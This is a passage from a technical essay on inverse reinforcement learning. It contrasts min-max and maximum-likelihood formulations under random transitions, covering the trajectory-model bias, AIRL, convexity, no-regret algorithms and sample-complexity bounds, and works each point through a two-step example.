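which depends on the reward and does not average to zero. The discounted min-max loss therefore matches a likelihood in which the log-probability at step t has weight γᵗ⁻¹. As Gleave and Toyer note, the weighted likelihood does not correspond to a normalised probability distribution over runs.

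In the well-specified case, the choice of weights does not affect the solution. For any positive weights wₜ, the average loss is a constant plus Σ wₜ Dₜ(r), where Dₜ(r) is the average divergence at step t between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's. A reward that reproduces the expert makes every Dₜ zero at once, so it minimises the sum. Wei and colleagues similarly remark that discounting the likelihood does not change the optimum when the classes of rewards and transition laws are expressive enough.

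In a misspecified class, lowering Dₜ at one step can raise it at another, in which case the fit depends on the weights. Suppose γ = 1/2 and β = 1 in the two-step example. The expert tosses a fair coin at step one, and at step two chooses like an agent with θ = (2, 4). The coin toss fits only rewards with θx = θy, so no reward explains both steps. Min-max IRL and the weighted likelihood both give θ = (2.72, 3.24), while the ordinary likelihood gives (2.53, 3.35). The discount halves the weight on step two, so the weighted fit moves the two rewards closer together to match the coin toss better.

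This condition is easy to overlook. Rawat and Rust state the equivalence for discounted feature totals and a likelihood without discount weights, but the gradient they give is for the likelihood with discount weights.

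## A second likelihood that differs even with unlimited data

The equivalence theorem concerns the likelihood of the expert's actions, each given the state the agent was in at the time. "Maximum entropy IRL" is also the name of an older model with a different likelihood, which Brian Ziebart and three co-authors published in 2008, two years before the causal-entropy version. It assigns a probability directly to each whole run. With β = 1, as throughout this section, a run τ with total reward R(τ) has probability

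p(τ) = P₀(s₁) · P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · … · exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to one. We call this the trajectory model, and we call the soft-optimal policy under the true transition law the causal model. When transitions are random, the two models assign different probabilities to the expert's actions, so more data does not make their estimates agree.

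The two likelihoods agree when the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Every transition residual is then zero, so by the identity for one run, the log-probabilities of its actions add up to R(τ) − V₁(s₁). The run therefore has probability exp(R(τ)) / exp(V₁(s₁)), which is the trajectory formula with Z = exp(V₁(s₁)).

Road networks come close to this case, since a turn at a junction leads to a known street. Rawat and Rust report that the 2008 work predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They partly credit deterministic transitions for the success of a later application to taxis in Shanghai.

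### How the trajectory model values a gamble

In the two-step example with θ = (4, 2), x is now the better state to reach. The soft values at step two are 4.018 in x and 2.127 in y, and their exponentials are 55.6 and 8.4. Action a leads to y for certain and has weight 8.4 in both models. Action b is a gamble between x and y.

The causal model averages the values before taking the exponential. This gives b a weight of 21.6, the geometric mean of 55.6 and 8.4, and a probability of 21.6/(21.6 + 8.4) = 0.72. The trajectory model adds the weights of whole runs, so it averages the exponentials. Their arithmetic mean is 32.0, which gives b a probability of 0.79. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, and the two are equal only if all the outcomes have the same value.

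The trajectory model also changes the transition probabilities. After the agent picks b, it reaches x with probability 55.6/(55.6 + 8.4) = 0.87 under the model, although the true probability is 0.5. The run in which the agent picks b, reaches x and picks a has probability 0.68 under the model, but no policy can produce that run with probability above 0.5.

Suppose the agent may replace the true transition law with any other, but the KL divergence from the new law to the true one is subtracted from its total. Raising the chance of x from 0.5 to 0.87 increases the expected next value by 0.70 and incurs a penalty of 0.30, so the value of the gamble rises from 3.07 to 3.47. The highest total the agent can achieve this way is log Z.

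Gleave and Toyer illustrate the bias with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If we count each reward once, without discounting, the trajectory model gives the shortcut a probability of one third. The bad outcome adds almost nothing to a sum of exponentials, so the risk only halves the shortcut's weight. Under the causal model, the agent takes the shortcut about once in 10²² runs.

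The same bias appears in research that treats control as inference. In this setting, a run τ goes well with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), and an observer who learns that a run went well infers which actions the agent probably took. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that entropy-regularised control is exactly this inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and a variational approximation to it when they are random.

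The exact answer goes wrong under random dynamics because a good outcome is evidence of good luck as well as good actions. The variational version avoids this by holding the transition law fixed and inferring only the actions. *RL + Inference* (2018), a set of slides on Levine's paper, approximates the exact version's value for an action as the action's reward plus the value of the best possible next state, and calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking.

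### What happens to the recovered reward

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for (4, 2) and we fit the trajectory model to unlimited demonstrations. Leaving out transition probabilities, which are the same for every reward, the average loss of a reward is

log Z − expert's return = (J\* − expert's return) + (log Z − J\*).

The first bracket is the min-max loss, which the true reward minimises. The second is the extra value that an agent could gain if it could choose the outcomes of its actions. It is never negative, and it is zero when the reachable outcomes of each action are equally valuable, so minimising the sum favours rewards under which chance affects value less. At (4, 2), the min-max loss is 0.859 and the second bracket is 0.298. Minimising the sum gives (2.84, 2.21), where the min-max loss is 0.913 and the second bracket is 0.024.

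The table also includes a milder variant, which fits the trajectory model's action probabilities to the expert's actions but leaves its next-state predictions out of the fit. The last column gives the probability of b at step one for an agent that is soft-optimal for the recovered reward.

| Likelihood | Recovered (θx, θy) | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | (4, 2) | 0.72 |
| Trajectory, whole runs | (2.84, 2.21) | 0.57 |
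| Trajectory, actions only | (3.59, 2.04) | 0.67 |

An observer who uses the trajectory model expects that an agent that wants x will reach it more often than the transition law allows. The expert reaches x after only half of its gambles, so the observer infers too low a reward for x. For an expert with θ = (2, 4), the whole-run estimate is (2.73, 3.56), so the two estimated rewards are again closer together than the true ones.

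A more flexible reward class makes this worse. If each of the six reachable state-action pairs has its own reward, the trajectory model can reproduce the expert's runs exactly. This requires x and y to have equal probability after b, and therefore equal soft values. The only rewards that give this exact fit are the myopic reward, log p(a | s), and versions of it with a constant added at each step. These rewards do not capture the expert's preference for x.

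### The adversarial-network identity

Z is a sum over all possible runs, and a robot has far too many possible runs to list. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, estimates Z by importance sampling. It draws runs from a policy and weights each one by exp(R(τ)) divided by the run's probability under that policy. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that this procedure is a form of generative adversarial network. The policy acts as the generator and a classifier as the discriminator, as in GAIL.

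GAIL's discriminator can be any classifier, but Finn and colleagues give theirs the form

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)),

where q(τ) is the known probability of the run under the current policy. Training adjusts only R and Z. The proof has three steps:

1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.
2. At that value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward parameters equals the gradient of the trajectory model's loss.
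3. The generator's loss is, up to a constant, the negative of expected reward plus the entropy of the policy's runs.

According to a footnote, the formula applies only to deterministic next states, but the analysis stays largely the same with random ones because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward and cancel from likelihood ratios. This is correct for the identity. If exp(R(τ)) / Z and q(τ) both include the transition factors, the factors cancel in D, and the generator's entropy bonus covers only its own choices. If only q(τ) included them, the generator would get an undeserved bonus of log 2 for the random outcome of action b.

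The cancellation doesn't turn the trajectory model into the causal one, because Z still averages exponentials over lucky and unlucky outcomes. An exact version of the algorithm would estimate θ as (2.84, 2.21) when the expert has θ = (4, 2). The generator also can't match the trajectory model, which is its target, because it has to act under the real transition law. Its best policy is the soft-optimal one, whose distribution over runs has a KL divergence of log Z − J\* from the trajectory model.

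The importance weights make the algorithm follow the gradient of the trajectory model's likelihood. An implementation that sampled runs from the soft-optimal policy and weighted them equally would follow the gradient of the causal likelihood instead.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discriminator over whole runs learns badly, which they attribute to high variance. On the Half-Cheetah robot it led to a score of −671, when the expert scored 1,811 and random actions 988. Their method, AIRL, classifies single steps and scored 1,840. The discriminator is

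D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Fu and colleagues say they work in the causal framework, but they write the likelihood of the demonstrations with the trajectory formula. Their proof that AIRL's discriminator follows this likelihood's gradient requires the policy to visit state-action pairs as often as the model predicts. When transitions are random, generally no policy can do that. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL can be derived from the causal model instead, but that many of its key results still hold only in deterministic environments.

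The result about what f learns also holds without determinism. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so f(s, a) = log p(a | s), which is again the myopic reward.

To get a reward that transfers to new dynamics, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a potential h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

If the true reward also depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic, then at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant. The proof also needs the states to be linked through common predecessors. Determinism matters because f has to match log p(a | s), which doesn't depend on the next state, while f does.

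In the first step of the two-step example, the expert with θ = (4, 2) picks b with probability 0.72, so f must equal log 0.72 after b, whether the agent lands in x or in y. This forces h to be the same in both states. But then f has the same value after a as after b, although the expert picks a with probability 0.28. No choice of g and h satisfies all three conditions.

If we use the true reward for g and the true values for h, f differs from its target by the transition residual, which here is 0.946 or −0.946. Fu and colleagues describe f in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The estimate is correct on average, but the discriminator's loss is not linear in f, so the errors do not cancel in training.

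AIRL can still work outside the conditions of the proof. In a test with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward up to a constant with the state-only version. That reward gave optimal performance under a new transition matrix, whereas a learned reward that also depended on the action gave performance little better than random. The test used only one simple reward, which was 1 for acting in one particular state.

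### Adapting the method to random transitions

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the potential of the state actually reached with its expected value:

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s).

This removes the residual from f. For an undiscounted problem, training the discriminator is provably equivalent to maximising the causal likelihood, provided that f and the policy are soft-optimal for the current reward. However, the learner needs the transition probabilities, which it estimates with an ensemble of neural networks during training. The loss in performance vanishes as the error in this estimate goes to zero.

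Zhan and colleagues report that their algorithm outperforms existing methods on simulated robots with random transitions and is competitive on deterministic ones. The algorithm also reuses old data and trains on runs generated by the learned transition model, so the expected potential may account for only part of the improvement. The algorithm can't rule out potential shaping, because r can depend on the action.

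Economists remove that ambiguity by fixing the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. In it, Lee and co-authors assign zero to both the reward for stopping and the potential of the state that follows.

### The formula in recent work

Some recent papers use the trajectory formula without restricting it to deterministic transitions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision process with transition probabilities but makes the probability of a run proportional to exp(R(τ)) alone. Its experiments use a deterministic gridworld, where this formula is correct. With random transitions, leaving out the transition factors makes an action more likely just because it has more possible outcomes. In the two-step example, b would get a probability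 of 2/3 even if x and y were equally good.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) infers an expert's goal from a single demonstration. It assumes the causal model, in which the expert maximises reward plus the entropy of its actions, but uses the trajectory formula, including the transition factors, for the likelihood of a run. This assumption and this likelihood are consistent only if transitions are deterministic.

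Bayesian inference with this likelihood can settle on the wrong reward. Suppose an observer of the expert with θ = (4, 2) starts with even odds between that reward and (3, 2). Under the trajectory formula, each run adds 0.20 on average to the log-odds of (3, 2). At that average rate, ten runs give odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of (3, 2), and further runs tend to increase them.

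## Why they separate on finite data when transitions are random

Good and bad luck in the transitions cancel in expectation, but rarely exactly in a finite sample. The average of the summed transition residuals is then the gap between β times the average likelihood loss and the average min-max loss.

In the two-step example, only action b has a random outcome. Suppose the expert picks b at step one in m of n demonstrations and reaches y in k of those m. Each run that reaches y has a residual of (V₂(y) − V₂(x))/2, and each run that stays in x has the same residual with a minus sign. The gap is therefore

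(2k − m)/(2n) · (V₂(y) − V₂(x)).

With a hundred demonstrations from the expert with θ = (2, 4), m is about 28 and the gap at the true reward is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. This gap can change the ranking of candidate rewards because its size depends on the reward. At (3, 4) the two states are closer in value, so the gap is only about 0.026. This 0.024 difference is nearly as large as the 0.028 by which (2, 4) beats (3, 4) on unlimited data.

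The general formula has the same structure. Write μ̂ₜ(s, a) for the share of demonstrations that take action a in state s at step t, and P̂ₜ(s′ | s, a) for the observed frequency of each next state. Apart from luck in the starting state, the gap is

Σ μ̂ₜ(s, a) · [ P̂ₜ(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a) ] · Vₜ₊₁(s′),

with the sum over steps, states, actions and next states. It is large when the observed frequencies are far from the true probabilities and the possible next states differ a lot in value.

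### One demonstration, two directions

Suppose the only demonstration is the run in which the agent picks b, reaches y and picks a. At the starting point θ = (0, 0) with β = 1, the current policy picks each action with probability 1/2 in every state. The table shows the expected feature totals (how often the agent takes a in x and in y at step two) at each stage of the run, assuming the current policy makes all the remaining choices.

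| Point in the run | Expected totals (x, y) | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first choice | (0.125, 0.375) | | |
| After picking b | (0.25, 0.25) | (+0.125, −0.125) | Choice |
| After reaching y | (0, 0.5) | (−0.25, +0.25) | Luck |
| After picking a | (0, 1) | (0, +0.5) | Choice |

A gradient step on the min-max loss moves θ along the sum of all three changes, (−0.125, +0.625). A gradient step on the likelihood loss moves θ along the sum of only the changes that come from choices, (+0.125, +0.375). The derivatives of the two losses with respect to θx are therefore +1/8 and −1/8, so the methods move θx in opposite directions.

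Action a would have taken the agent to y for certain, so an expert who picks b instead has accepted a chance of staying in x. This is evidence that x is valuable, and maximum likelihood raises θx to make the choice of b more likely. The min-max loss compares only total rewards. The expert collected nothing in x, while the current policy takes action a there in an eighth of its runs, so lowering θx reduces the best policy's advantage over the expert.

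The opposite slopes also prove that the equivalence theorem can't extend to this dataset under the same pairing of rewards and policies. If one loss were an increasing function of the other, they would rise and fall together.

Fully optimizing the two objectives produces policies that favor different first actions. With each weight limited to between −5 and 5, the min-max estimate is (−5, 5), and its soft-optimal policy picks b 8% of the time, although the only demonstration begins with b. The likelihood estimate is about (5, 2.25), and its policy picks b 79% of the time. One demonstration is far too little to learn from, but the example shows which information each loss uses.

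The same effect appears, more mildly, in larger samples. Suppose the expert with θ = (2, 4) makes every choice in the sample exactly as often as its policy prescribes, but b leads to y 60% of the time instead of 50%. A deviation of that size is ordinary for a hundred demonstrations. The likelihood estimate is still exactly (2, 4), since that reward matches every observed choice frequency. The min-max estimate is (1.74, 4.29) because it has to match totals that include too many visits to y. The excess is due to chance, but it changes the estimated preferences even though the learner's model correctly has b leading to y half the time.

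Luck in the transitions can also affect the likelihood estimate. Where the transitions land determines how many choices the sample contains from x and from y, and so how much weight each state gets. If no reward in the class reproduces all the choice frequencies, the estimate is a compromise between them that depends on these weights.

### One policy, many min-max losses

Potential shaping never changes the likelihood of a demonstration, but it can change the min-max loss on a finite sample. For the run just discussed, the reward (2, 4) has a likelihood loss of 1.292 and a min-max loss of 0.346. The shaped reward from the earlier comparison of three rewards, with potentials of 6 for x and −4 for y at step two, gives the same policy and likelihood loss, but its min-max loss is 5.346.

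Shaping changes the loss because it changes how lucky the expert's observed transition was. Under the shaped reward, x is the valuable state at step two, so reaching y was bad luck and the expert's return looks poor. Reversing the signs of the potentials makes reaching y very good luck, and the min-max loss is then −4.654. Larger potentials with these signs lower the loss without limit. If the class contains every reward, the empirical min-max loss therefore has no minimum on this demonstration, although all these rewards describe the same behaviour. Min-max IRL needs either a bounded reward class or a correction like that of Villin and colleagues, who remove the shaping directions before fitting.

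### When the gap vanishes

The two losses agree, up to the factor β, when all transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, they can also agree by chance if good and bad luck in the observed outcomes cancel out. In the example, this happens when exactly half of the b runs reach y. The losses also agree at any reward that makes all possible outcomes of each action equally valuable, such as θx = θy in the example.

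A random starting state causes a gap that is easy to remove. Suppose we drop the first step of the example, so the agent starts in x or y with equal probability and acts once. Seven of ten demonstrations start in x, and the expert picks a in six of those seven, so the observed total for a in x is 0.6. No policy can reach 0.6 because only half of all runs start in x. The min-max loss therefore keeps falling as θx rises, and there is no finite estimate.

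The remedy is to compute J\* with the observed starting states instead of the true distribution. The policy's total is then 0.7 times its probability of a in x. This equals 0.6 when that probability is 6/7, so θx is log 6, or about 1.79, the same as the likelihood estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that if only the starting state is random, β times the empirical likelihood loss is exactly the min-max loss with the observed starts. The substitution is harmless because the soft-optimal policy in each state doesn't depend on how often runs start there.

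The two losses would also agree if the learner planned with the observed frequencies P̂ for later transitions, but this can change the soft-optimal policy, which does depend on the transition law. In the single demonstration, b led to y, so the learner would assume that b always leads to y, just as a does. The first choice would then make no difference and carry no information, and θx would have no effect on either loss. The two formulations would agree because the learner had discarded what it knew about where b leads.

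### Convexity

The gap also affects how hard the estimates are to compute. A loss is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is global, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't settle on a poor answer.

The min-max loss is convex in the reward for any data and any transitions. For a fixed policy, the policy's return minus the expert's return plus the entropy bonus is affine in the reward. The min-max loss is the maximum of these affine functions over all policies, so it is convex. If the reward is linear in its weights, the loss is also convex in the weights, but this is generally not true if the reward is a neural network.

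The likelihood loss is the min-max loss plus the residuals, divided by β. Each soft value is convex in the reward, but a residual is one soft value minus an average of others, so it need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the two-step example, which comes from their paper, to show that this can make the likelihood loss non-convex. The dataset is again the single run in which the agent picks b, reaches y and picks a. The reward in the middle row of the table is the midpoint between the other two.

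| Candidate (θx, θy) | Probability of b at step one | Min-max loss | Gap | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.203 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.258 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

At the midpoint, the min-max loss is below the average of the two ends, as convexity requires, but the likelihood loss is higher than at either end.

The hump comes from the value of x. An agent in x can always pick b for a reward of zero, so V₂(x) can't fall below zero however low θx is. Moving from (2, 4) to the midpoint lowers V₂(x) from 2.13 to 0.31, while V₂(y) drops by only about 1. Staying in x becomes much less attractive, and the probability of b falls. On the second half of the line, V₂(x) can fall by at most 0.31, while V₂(y) drops by nearly 1 again, so the probability of b rises.

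If a loss is higher somewhere between two points than at either point, it isn't even quasiconvex. Quasiconvexity is weaker than convexity and requires only that the loss on the line between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. An increasing rescaling, such as squaring or exponentiating a positive loss, can make some nonconvex losses convex, but not one that isn't quasiconvex.

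The result is consistent with the converse part of the equivalence theorem, by which maximum-likelihood IRL is min-max IRL over myopic rewards on any dataset. The min-max loss is convex in the myopic reward, but the set of myopic rewards isn't convex. Averaging the myopic rewards for (2, 4) and (−4, 2) amounts to taking geometric means of the two policies' probabilities. In x at step two, these means are 0.126 for a and 0.342 for b, which add up to 0.47 instead of 1. The average therefore isn't the myopic reward of any policy, so a search confined to myopic rewards can't pass through it.

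With deterministic transitions, the likelihood loss is convex in the reward even if the starting state is random, because it equals a min-max loss that uses the observed starting states.

### What a published likelihood algorithm optimises

Zeng and colleagues' global guarantee for linear rewards relies on their log-likelihood being concave, or equivalently on the loss being convex. This is consistent with the counterexample because they define the likelihood as an average over the expert's true distribution of runs, and that average equals the negative of the min-max objective.

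In practice, the algorithm draws expert trajectories from a stored dataset. For linear rewards, it updates θ in the direction of the expert's discounted feature totals minus the learner's. If the learner's policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, this update, averaged over the dataset, is a gradient descent step on the empirical min-max loss. Starting from θ = (0, 0), with the single demonstration above and no discounting, the update moves θ in the direction (−0.125, +0.625). This lowers θx, although raising θx would make the demonstration more likely.

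On a finite dataset, the convergence result for linear rewards therefore still applies, but to the min-max estimate. *Maximum likelihood* in the algorithm's name describes what it computes on unlimited data or with deterministic transitions. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) repeats the claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal likelihood for linear rewards, and that claim needs the same qualification.

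In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) also optimise an objective of the min-max type for a learner who plans with an estimated transition law. They present it as a computationally tractable surrogate for the likelihood. The surrogate omits the likelihood's term for errors in the estimated law.

The robot experiments reported earlier would barely have shown the difference. The standard MuJoCo tasks have deterministic physics and only small random variations in the starting position, so the two losses are nearly the same on them.

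The gradient of the empirical likelihood requires more planning than the min-max gradient. It sums, over the demonstrated choices, the expected feature totals after each choice minus the expected totals before it, divided by β. The learner must therefore predict what its current policy would do from every state and action in the demonstrations, while the min-max gradient needs only runs from the starting state. Both are easy to compute on a small problem, but on a robot the likelihood gradient requires either a simulator that can restart from any recorded state or a learned estimate of future feature totals.

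### Min-max IRL as a repeated game

Each evaluation of the min-max loss requires the best policy for the current reward, so convexity alone doesn't give an efficient algorithm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reduce the problem to no-regret learning, in which a reward player and a policy player repeat the min-max game for K rounds and adjust as they go. In round k, the reward player picks a reward rₖ and the policy player picks a policy πₖ. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all K rounds than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight.

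If the reward class is convex, the average of the K rewards has a min-max loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

(reward player's regret + policy player's regret) / K.

The proof compares two quantities with the average payoff that the players actually produced:

1. The payoff is affine in the reward, so the average reward's payoff against any policy is the average of the payoffs of r₁, …, r_K against it. The min-max loss of the average reward is the largest such value, which exceeds the actual average payoff by exactly the policy player's regret divided by K.
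2. For any reward, the best policy does at least as well as the average of π₁, …, π_K. The minimum of the min-max loss is therefore at least the lowest average payoff that a single reward could have achieved against those policies. This is below the actual average payoff by exactly the reward player's regret divided by K.

Subtracting one from the other gives the bound. The argument doesn't require the payoff to be concave in the policy or use a minimax theorem.

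The reward player's part is easy for linear rewards with bounded weights. After each round, the player adds to the weights a small multiple of the difference between the expert's observed feature totals and the policy's. If the weights leave the allowed set, the player moves them back to the nearest allowed point. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that the regret of this procedure grows only as √K, so its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/√K. Zeng and colleagues again use this update.

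The policy player has the harder task because it must solve a planning problem whose reward changes every round. In a small problem with known transitions, it can see the current reward and solve the soft Bellman equations exactly, so it has no regret. In a large problem, the reduction assumes an oracle, a reinforcement-learning procedure guaranteed to return a policy within ε of the best one for each reward. The oracle adds at most ε to the final error, but running it for each reward brings back the nested loop.

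A policy player that needs less computation would improve its policy only slightly in each round. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite two papers with such a player, in which its regret grows as √K. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2022) cover problems with finitely many states and actions, and Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) cover discounted problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Both papers apply their algorithms to the game without the entropy bonus and give guarantees for the policy, not the reward. The case for calling min-max IRL tractable in large problems therefore depends on how well such methods work in the regularised game.

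The worst-case bound can greatly overstate the number of rounds needed. In the two-step example, suppose the weight vector has length at most 5 and the policy player plans exactly. The standard regret bound then guarantees an error below 0.01 only after two million rounds. The problem is much easier than this bound suggests because entropy makes J\* smooth. With β = 1, the curvature of J\* in this example never exceeds 1/2, so ordinary gradient descent from (0, 0) with step size 2 on the expert's exact feature totals provably gets within 0.01 of the minimum in 500 rounds.

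### Whether fitting the likelihood is hard

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that it is unclear whether maximum-likelihood IRL is computationally tractable when transitions are random. This is the right reading of their counterexample to convexity, because convexity guarantees that local search will succeed, but many nonconvex problems are also easy to solve.

The counterexample has no poor local minimum. On its single demonstration, raising θx always makes the choice of b more likely, so the likelihood loss slopes downwards in θx everywhere and has no stationary point.

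In fact, no dataset can give the two-step example two competing local minima. Let B be the fitted probability of b at step one. Suppose the n demonstrations reach x at step two Nx times and take a there Ax times, with Ny and Ay the same counts for y. Setting both derivatives of the likelihood loss to zero gives

probability of a in x = Ax / (Nx − c), probability of a in y = Ay / (Ny + c), where c = (m − nB)/2.

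A higher B means a lower c, which lowers the fitted probability of a in x and raises it in y. The fitted θx then falls and θy rises, so b becomes a worse choice and the model assigns it a lower probability. Assuming a higher B therefore produces a lower B, so at most one assumed value can match the value it produces. If the expert takes each action at least once in each state at step two, the loss also grows without limit in every direction, so it has a minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any starting point.

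This argument depends on the example having only one random transition and two parameters, so we can conclude little from it about larger problems. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is a more general tool for those. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and gradient descent on a smooth loss approaches the minimum at a geometric rate. The function u² + 3 sin² u satisfies the condition even though it curves downwards on several intervals. Kang uses the condition to argue for convergence on a related nonconvex objective, which combines the likelihood with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. That result doesn't cover the likelihood of exactly soft-optimal policies, but a proof that it is tractable might take a similar approach.

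Another possible approach is to start from the min-max estimate, which convex optimisation can find when rewards are linear. With enough data from a well-specified expert, this estimate is close to the true reward. If the weights are identifiable, the population likelihood loss curves upwards there and the empirical loss should too, so a local search from the min-max estimate should find the nearby likelihood optimum. A guarantee for a given number of demonstrations would require a bound on how far the curvature of the empirical likelihood can deviate from its average. The min-max loss needs no such bound because its curvature comes entirely from J\* and is the same for every dataset. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave the corresponding analysis of the likelihood to future work.

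## How many demonstrations each formulation needs

Randomness in the transitions affects the min-max estimate but mostly cancels out of the likelihood estimate, so the two formulations can need different amounts of data for the same accuracy. Until recently, the known guarantees for IRL were too weak to show the difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarise them as bounds on the excess loss, which is the population loss of the estimate minus the lowest in the class. These bounds fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grow with the square of the horizon. At that rate, cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Guarantees for the reward weights also required the expert to visit every state often enough, and most results covered only finitely many states and actions.

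### The 1/n guarantee

The 2026 result for min-max IRL replaces 1/√n with 1/n, so a tenth of the error takes ten times the data. It makes three assumptions:

1. The reward is linear, θ · φₜ(s, a). The weight vector θ has length at most Bθ, and the feature total from any step to the end of a run has length at most Bφ.
2. The entropy weight β is positive.
3. The loss curves upwards in every direction at θ\*, the best weights in the class. Equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian H at θ\* is positive.

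The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class or visit every state. If potential shaping leaves some directions without curvature, the proof still works once the learner removes those directions.

Let θ̂ be the min-max estimate from n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors, the theorem bounds two errors:

(θ̂ − θ\*) · H(θ̂ − θ\*) ≤ ε and excess trajectory KL divergence ≤ ε/β,

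where ε = d\* log(1/δ)/n + Bφ² log²(1/δ)/(λn²).

The number d\* is the effective dimension, explained below. The squared parameter error is weighted by H, so an error in a direction that barely changes behaviour adds little to the total. A small weighted error means that the learned policy is close to the best one in the class, but a reward weight with little effect on behaviour may still be far off. That could affect a planner that uses the reward in a new environment.

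The theorem also needs a minimum sample size. Write A for the largest possible total advantage of a run, measured in features: the sum, over the agent's choices, of the expected feature totals after the choice minus the expected totals before it. Then n must be at least a constant times

A log(1/δ)/(βλ) · max(A d\*/β, Bφ).

In the two-step example, Bφ is 1 and A is √2.5, about 1.58. With β = 1 and the constants from the proof, 95% confidence requires about 6,000 demonstrations when θ\* = (0, 0) and about 39,000 when θ\* = (2, 4). The second number is larger mainly because λ is about five times smaller. λ is smaller because an agent with θ = (2, 4) rarely reaches x, and its choices at step two rarely vary. The theorem doesn't assume that the expert visits every state, but rarely visited states still increase the minimum sample size by making λ smaller.

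These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but far fewer would probably be enough. With 6,000 demonstrations at (0, 0), the theorem guarantees an excess divergence below about 0.01, but the large-sample average is about 0.0002. Another version of the theorem has no minimum sample size but multiplies the divergence bound by up to 1 + 2ABθ/β, which is about 17 here if the weight vector has length at most 5.

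If the feature totals stay bounded as runs get longer, ε can depend on the horizon T only through d\* or λ. T can also affect the minimum sample size. In general A can be as large as 2T · Bφ, but with deterministic transitions it is at most 2Bφ.

### Why the error falls this quickly

For linear rewards, let e be the observed average feature totals minus the expert's expected totals. The empirical min-max loss is the population loss minus θ · e, so sampling error shifts the gradient by a constant and doesn't change the curvature.

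Suppose for a moment that the population loss were exactly quadratic. The tilt would then move the minimum from θ\* to θ\* + H⁻¹e, and the population loss there would exceed its lowest value by

½ e · H⁻¹e.

The length of e shrinks as 1/√n, so this excess shrinks as 1/n. Bounding only how much the tilt can change the loss at any one point gives the slower 1/√n rate, because the tilt is of that order.

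The real loss isn't quadratic, so the proof has to show that its curvature changes slowly. Let Z(v) be the total advantage of a run when the reward is v · φ, and let E denote the average over runs of the soft-optimal policy. The second derivative of J\* in direction v is E[Z(v)²]/β. The third derivative, taken twice in direction v and once in direction w, is E[Z(v)² Z(w)]/β². Since |Z(w)| ≤ A‖w‖, the absolute value of the third derivative is at most A‖w‖/β times the second derivative.

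This property is called pseudo-self-concordance. It implies that moving θ by a distance r changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(Ar/β). In the two-step example, a move of 0.1 changes the curvature by at most 17%. Near θ\*, the loss therefore lies between two quadratics with similar curvature. The minimum sample size ensures that the estimate is in this region, which gets smaller as β falls.

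### Effective dimension: choices and luck

The average of e · H⁻¹e is d\*/n, where

d\* = tr(ΣH⁻¹).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals in a single run, and the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When n is large and the limit on the weights doesn't bind, the expected excess trajectory KL divergence of the min-max estimate is about d\*/(2βn).

A run's feature totals differ from their average for two reasons: the expert's choices vary, and so do the outcomes of the transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these two kinds of variation are uncorrelated, so Σ is the sum of a covariance matrix for choices and one for luck. If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, the matrix for choices is exactly βH. It then contributes β to the trace for each of the d parameters:

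d\* = βd + tr(Σ_luck H⁻¹).

The likelihood gradient for a run contains only the changes in expected totals that come from choices, so its effective dimension in the well-specified case is d, however random the transitions are. For large n, the expected excess divergence is d/(2n) for maximum likelihood and d\*/(2βn) for min-max, so we compare d with d\*/β.

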